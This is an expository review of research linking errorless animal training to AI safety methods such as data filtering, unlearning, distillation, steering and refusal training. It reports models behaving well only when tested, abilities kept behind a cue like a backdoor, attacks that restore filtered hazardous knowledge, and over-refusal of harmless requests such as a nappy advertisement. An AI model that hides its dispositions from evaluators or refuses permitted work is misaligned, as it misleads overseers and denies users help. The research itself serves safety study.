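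A model can behave better in tests than elsewhere without being strategic. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to features common to tests from one that behaves well in tests to pursue different aims elsewhere. The two behave identically in tests. In both, suppression of unwanted behaviour is tied to the test setting, but the second model would be much more dangerous.

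Counting how often a model mentions a test is becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning models on documents about how safety tests work made them score as safer, though the models never mentioned a test.

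Alternatively, researchers can practise on a model whose response to tests is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add annotations called type hints to its Python code only when it was in a test. Changing the model's internal activity to resemble its activity in real use made it add fewer type hints. This shows that the technique can work, but a model that developed such a habit by itself might represent tests differently.

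More realistic tests would help, but some suspicion from models may be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test when given such a task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

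## Comparisons with models that never learned the behaviour

When a safety-trained model misbehaves in a new situation, researchers often cannot tell whether the old behaviour survived the safety training, because they have no comparison model that never learned it. They can make one by keeping the unwanted material out of training from the start. This resembles errorless training in that, ideally, the model never acquires the behaviour that later training would have to remove.

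### Exposure and practice

Terrace's errorless pigeons hardly ever pecked the S−, but they saw it in every session, so they had many chances to learn that no food came while it was lit. A model trained on filtered data may never be exposed to the unwanted material. It is closer to the control birds in the 1975 study of inhibition, which pecked at unfamiliar lines because they had never learned not to. A filtered model may likewise lack the unwanted knowledge but have no restraint against using it if somebody supplies it.

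A pigeon can watch a key without pecking it, but ordinary training makes a language model more likely to write any text it is shown, so exposure to bad text is also practice in producing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to separate exposure from practice. They scored training text for toxicity, private information or badly formatted code, and compared five ways of using the scores while training small models from scratch.

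One way was to filter out the text with bad scores. Another, *conditional training*, kept all the text but put a marker before each sentence to show whether its score was good or bad. The researchers then gave the model the "good" marker when they used it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* reports that this cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Conditional training was the best method overall, although filtering did better on a programming benchmark, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes.

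Conditional training resembles errorless training more than filtering does, because the model sees the bad text and learns to treat it differently. But the model also learns to write such text after the "bad" marker, whereas a pigeon trained without errors learns no cue for pecking the S−. The model therefore keeps the unwanted ability, tied to a cue, much like a model with a backdoor.

Korbak and colleagues also started conditional training late in some models, after ordinary training on half or 90 per cent of the text. These models generally wrote more offensive text than models that had the markers from the start, often much more. The researchers suggested that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, though they said they had no strong evidence for this. The models that started late also had conditional training on only about 1.6 billion or 330 million of the 3.3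 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so some of the difference may come from too little practice with the markers. Researchers could measure this effect by training a new model on only 1.6 billion marked tokens.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon.

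They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from the final stage. A milder version passed the suspect documents in the final stage to a second model, which read them and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

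The researchers tested the models on questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they made two stricter versions. In one, the model rated each answer separately, without being able to compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and filtering hardly affected their general knowledge.

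For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues treated the unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. This worked about as well as filtering on ordinary questions. They then retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. A treated model that relearns the material in a tenth of the steps a filtered model needs shows savings of 90 per cent.

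However, the filter was deliberately broad and must have also removed some harmless biology. The filtered models learned the hazardous material slowly, perhaps partly because they had been trained on less text about related subjects.

The researchers avoided this problem in another test by retraining the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text evidently did not teach the answers, or the filtered models would have improved too. Circuit breaking had therefore left the knowledge in the model, as ordinary unlearning usually does.

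A model that has never learned something can still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and their attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect suitable training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The data and questions they used, which also cover other hazardous subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also lacked restraint, as the comparison with the control pigeons would suggest. They answered questions about hazardous biology well when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking made both filtered and unfiltered models much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attack in which the researchers retrained the models and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

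### A released model with less hacking material

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had filtered part of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown during training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

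Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the cuts.

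Neither version is a control that never learned the behaviour, because both build on an earlier model, Kimi K3, which already solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Further training raised that score by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still good at hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

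Filtering probably achieved less here than in the biology experiment because it was applied late and because the ability to hack is harder to filter out than facts about viruses. A fact about a virus appears in relatively few documents, and a model that never reads them has little chance of working it out. But a person who understands how programs work can often find a flaw without having studied hacking, and the same seems true of a model trained on a lot of code.

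### Copying a treated model into a new network

Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned the unwanted material. Unlearning methods often try to make such a model's output match that of a model that never saw it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether even a near-perfect match would be enough.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-word probabilities on text in both languages, until their predictions barely differed. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same effect in arithmetic after training a model that could multiply and divide to match one that had learned only to add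 and subtract.

When Lee and colleagues trained a network with random initial parameters to match the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The matching procedure therefore did not cause the bilingual model's faster relearning. The bilingual model had kept a residue of Korean that no longer showed in its output. This is unusually strong evidence of suppression, because the comparison includes both a model that never learned Korean and a control for the corrective training.

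Lee and colleagues strengthened ordinary unlearning by adding a second step. After applying an unlearning method to a model, they trained a new network to imitate it, a process called *distillation*. The new network starts with random parameters and no knowledge, so it can learn only from the output it copies. These networks relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

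The result depended on how well the first step had worked. On the arithmetic task, RMU left the treated model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. A method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted material did better, with 80 and 1.3 per cent. Distillation still slowed relearning after RMU, but less than it did after the other method.

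Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated model and repairing it by distillation. They called this method UNDO. It changes each parameter θ to

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random number, β sets the amount of noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old parameter to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 becomes 0.2 + 0.06N. When α is 0 the model is unchanged, and when it is 1 nothing of the old model is left.

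A higher α made relearning slower, but the repair took longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, while filtering requires a decision about every document. UNDO would still be hugely expensive for a very large model. It is more attractive to developers who plan to distil a model anyway, as many do to make a smaller version that costs less to run.

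UNDO worked less well on an existing model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. With α = 0.25 and no noise, it consistently slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did not repair the model for long enough, as they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training. They also had no version of Gemma trained on filtered data for comparison, so it is hard to judge how close UNDO came to removing the hazardous knowledge.

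### When exposure to bad text helps

A language model may need to see some bad text before developers can train it to avoid writing such text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

Among models whose training data contained up to 20 per cent 4chan text, those trained on a larger share of it wrote more toxic text before any correction. The researchers then corrected the models in several ways, including *steering* and DPO. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model is writing. DPO is the preference training that earlier researchers had found to leave toxic components in place.

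The table compares models trained on clean text with models whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text. The two toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 and use different sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to its general ability.

| Correction | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | With 4chan: toxicity | With 4chan: loss |
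|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 and 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 and 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 and 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 and 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 and 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 and 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 and 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 and 13.0 | 2.73 |

Every correction left the 4chan models less toxic than the clean ones. But steering at the same nominal strength did more damage to the 4chan models, so it is fairer to compare models with a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan models and strong steering of the clean ones both gave a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan models were much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With DPO, the 4chan models were less toxic on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss as the clean ones.

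Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model represents rare concepts less distinctly. A network represents more concepts than it can keep separate, so their directions in its internal activity overlap. Correcting toxicity therefore disturbs unrelated concepts whose directions overlap with its own. If the overlap is 0.8 (on a scale where 1 means that the two concepts share a direction), shifting the activity by one unit along toxicity's direction also shifts it by 0.8 along the other concept's.

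In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others as it became more common in the training data. In the larger models, probes detected toxicity slightly but reliably more accurately if the training data had included 4chan text. But steering worked best in the models trained on data with 10 per cent 4chan text, and toxicity rose again when the proportion was higher.

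This does not conflict with the biology experiment. The models trained on filtered text still scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen, so they were not controls that had never learned the behaviour. Exposure to more toxic text made the behaviour easier to correct.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model needs no special information to be rude. The team also tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

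Making a behaviour easier to correct is also different from removing it. Steering does not change a model's parameters, so a 4chan model is as toxic as before when somebody switches the steering off. Li and colleagues tried to break through the steering with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 prompts with a strongly steered 4chan model and 46 per cent with a strongly steered clean one. This difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

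### Side effects in models with little to unlearn

Rilling found by-products in pigeons that had never developed a habit of pecking the S−. The equivalent question about AI models is whether safety training has side effects in a model that never behaved unsafely. The most familiar side effect is *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down harmless requests.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three open models on toxic requests paired with refusals. Two then resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful requests and the third 75 per cent, but they also refused over 20 per cent of requests that only sounded toxic. The researchers tracked the probability of a refusal in the smallest model and found that it rose early in training, even for an ordinary request.

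They attribute this to similarity. Training a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others that it represents in a similar way. If this is right, over-refusal should appear whether or not the model used to answer harmful requests, just as contrast appeared in Rilling's errorless birds. However, the experiment did not include a model that had never answered harmful requests.

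SafeLM is a family of models designed to be safe from the start. Its developers filtered the training text, rewrote harmful material so that it appeared in a safe context, and included examples of refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.3 per cent. SafeLM is a closer match for a pigeon trained without errors than a model that only had its data filtered, because its training introduced harmful subjects early, in a mild form, along with examples of the right response.

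SafeLM still over-refuses. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that it refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling this inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for nappies because they are children's products. This suggests that a model can over-refuse without a long history of harmful answers. But these two examples were chosen to illustrate a fault, and some attacks still worked on SafeLM, so it had not entirely avoided the unsafe behaviour.

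The experiment with 4chan text also allows a rough comparison of another side effect, damage to general ability. DPO raised the loss by 0.11 both in the models trained on clean text and in those trained with 4chan text, although the second group had more toxicity to correct. The damage therefore did not depend on how toxic the models had been. It may have had little to do with toxicity, because the preference data covered many subjects and could have made any model worse at predicting web text.

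No one seems to have published an experiment that applies the same safety training to models with and without a history of unsafe answers and then compares how often they refuse harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues came close by applying circuit breaking to both filtered and unfiltered models. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using hazardous information in a prompt, so a safety method can change the behaviour of a model that has no such knowledge to suppress. But they measured knowledge, and their models were not trained as chat assistants, so we can infer little about over-refusal from their results.

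A suitable experiment could start with two copies of a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Researchers would teach both copies to answer harmless requests and teach only one to answer harmful requests as well. They would then train both on the same refusals, because the choice of examples affects the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes over-refusal to developers' guidelines for their training data as well as to the training methods. If both copies refused harmless requests equally often, these refusals would be a by-product of the training. If the copy that had answered harmful requests refused harmless requests more often, its history would have contributed, but researchers would still have to test whether the old behaviour was easier to bring back.
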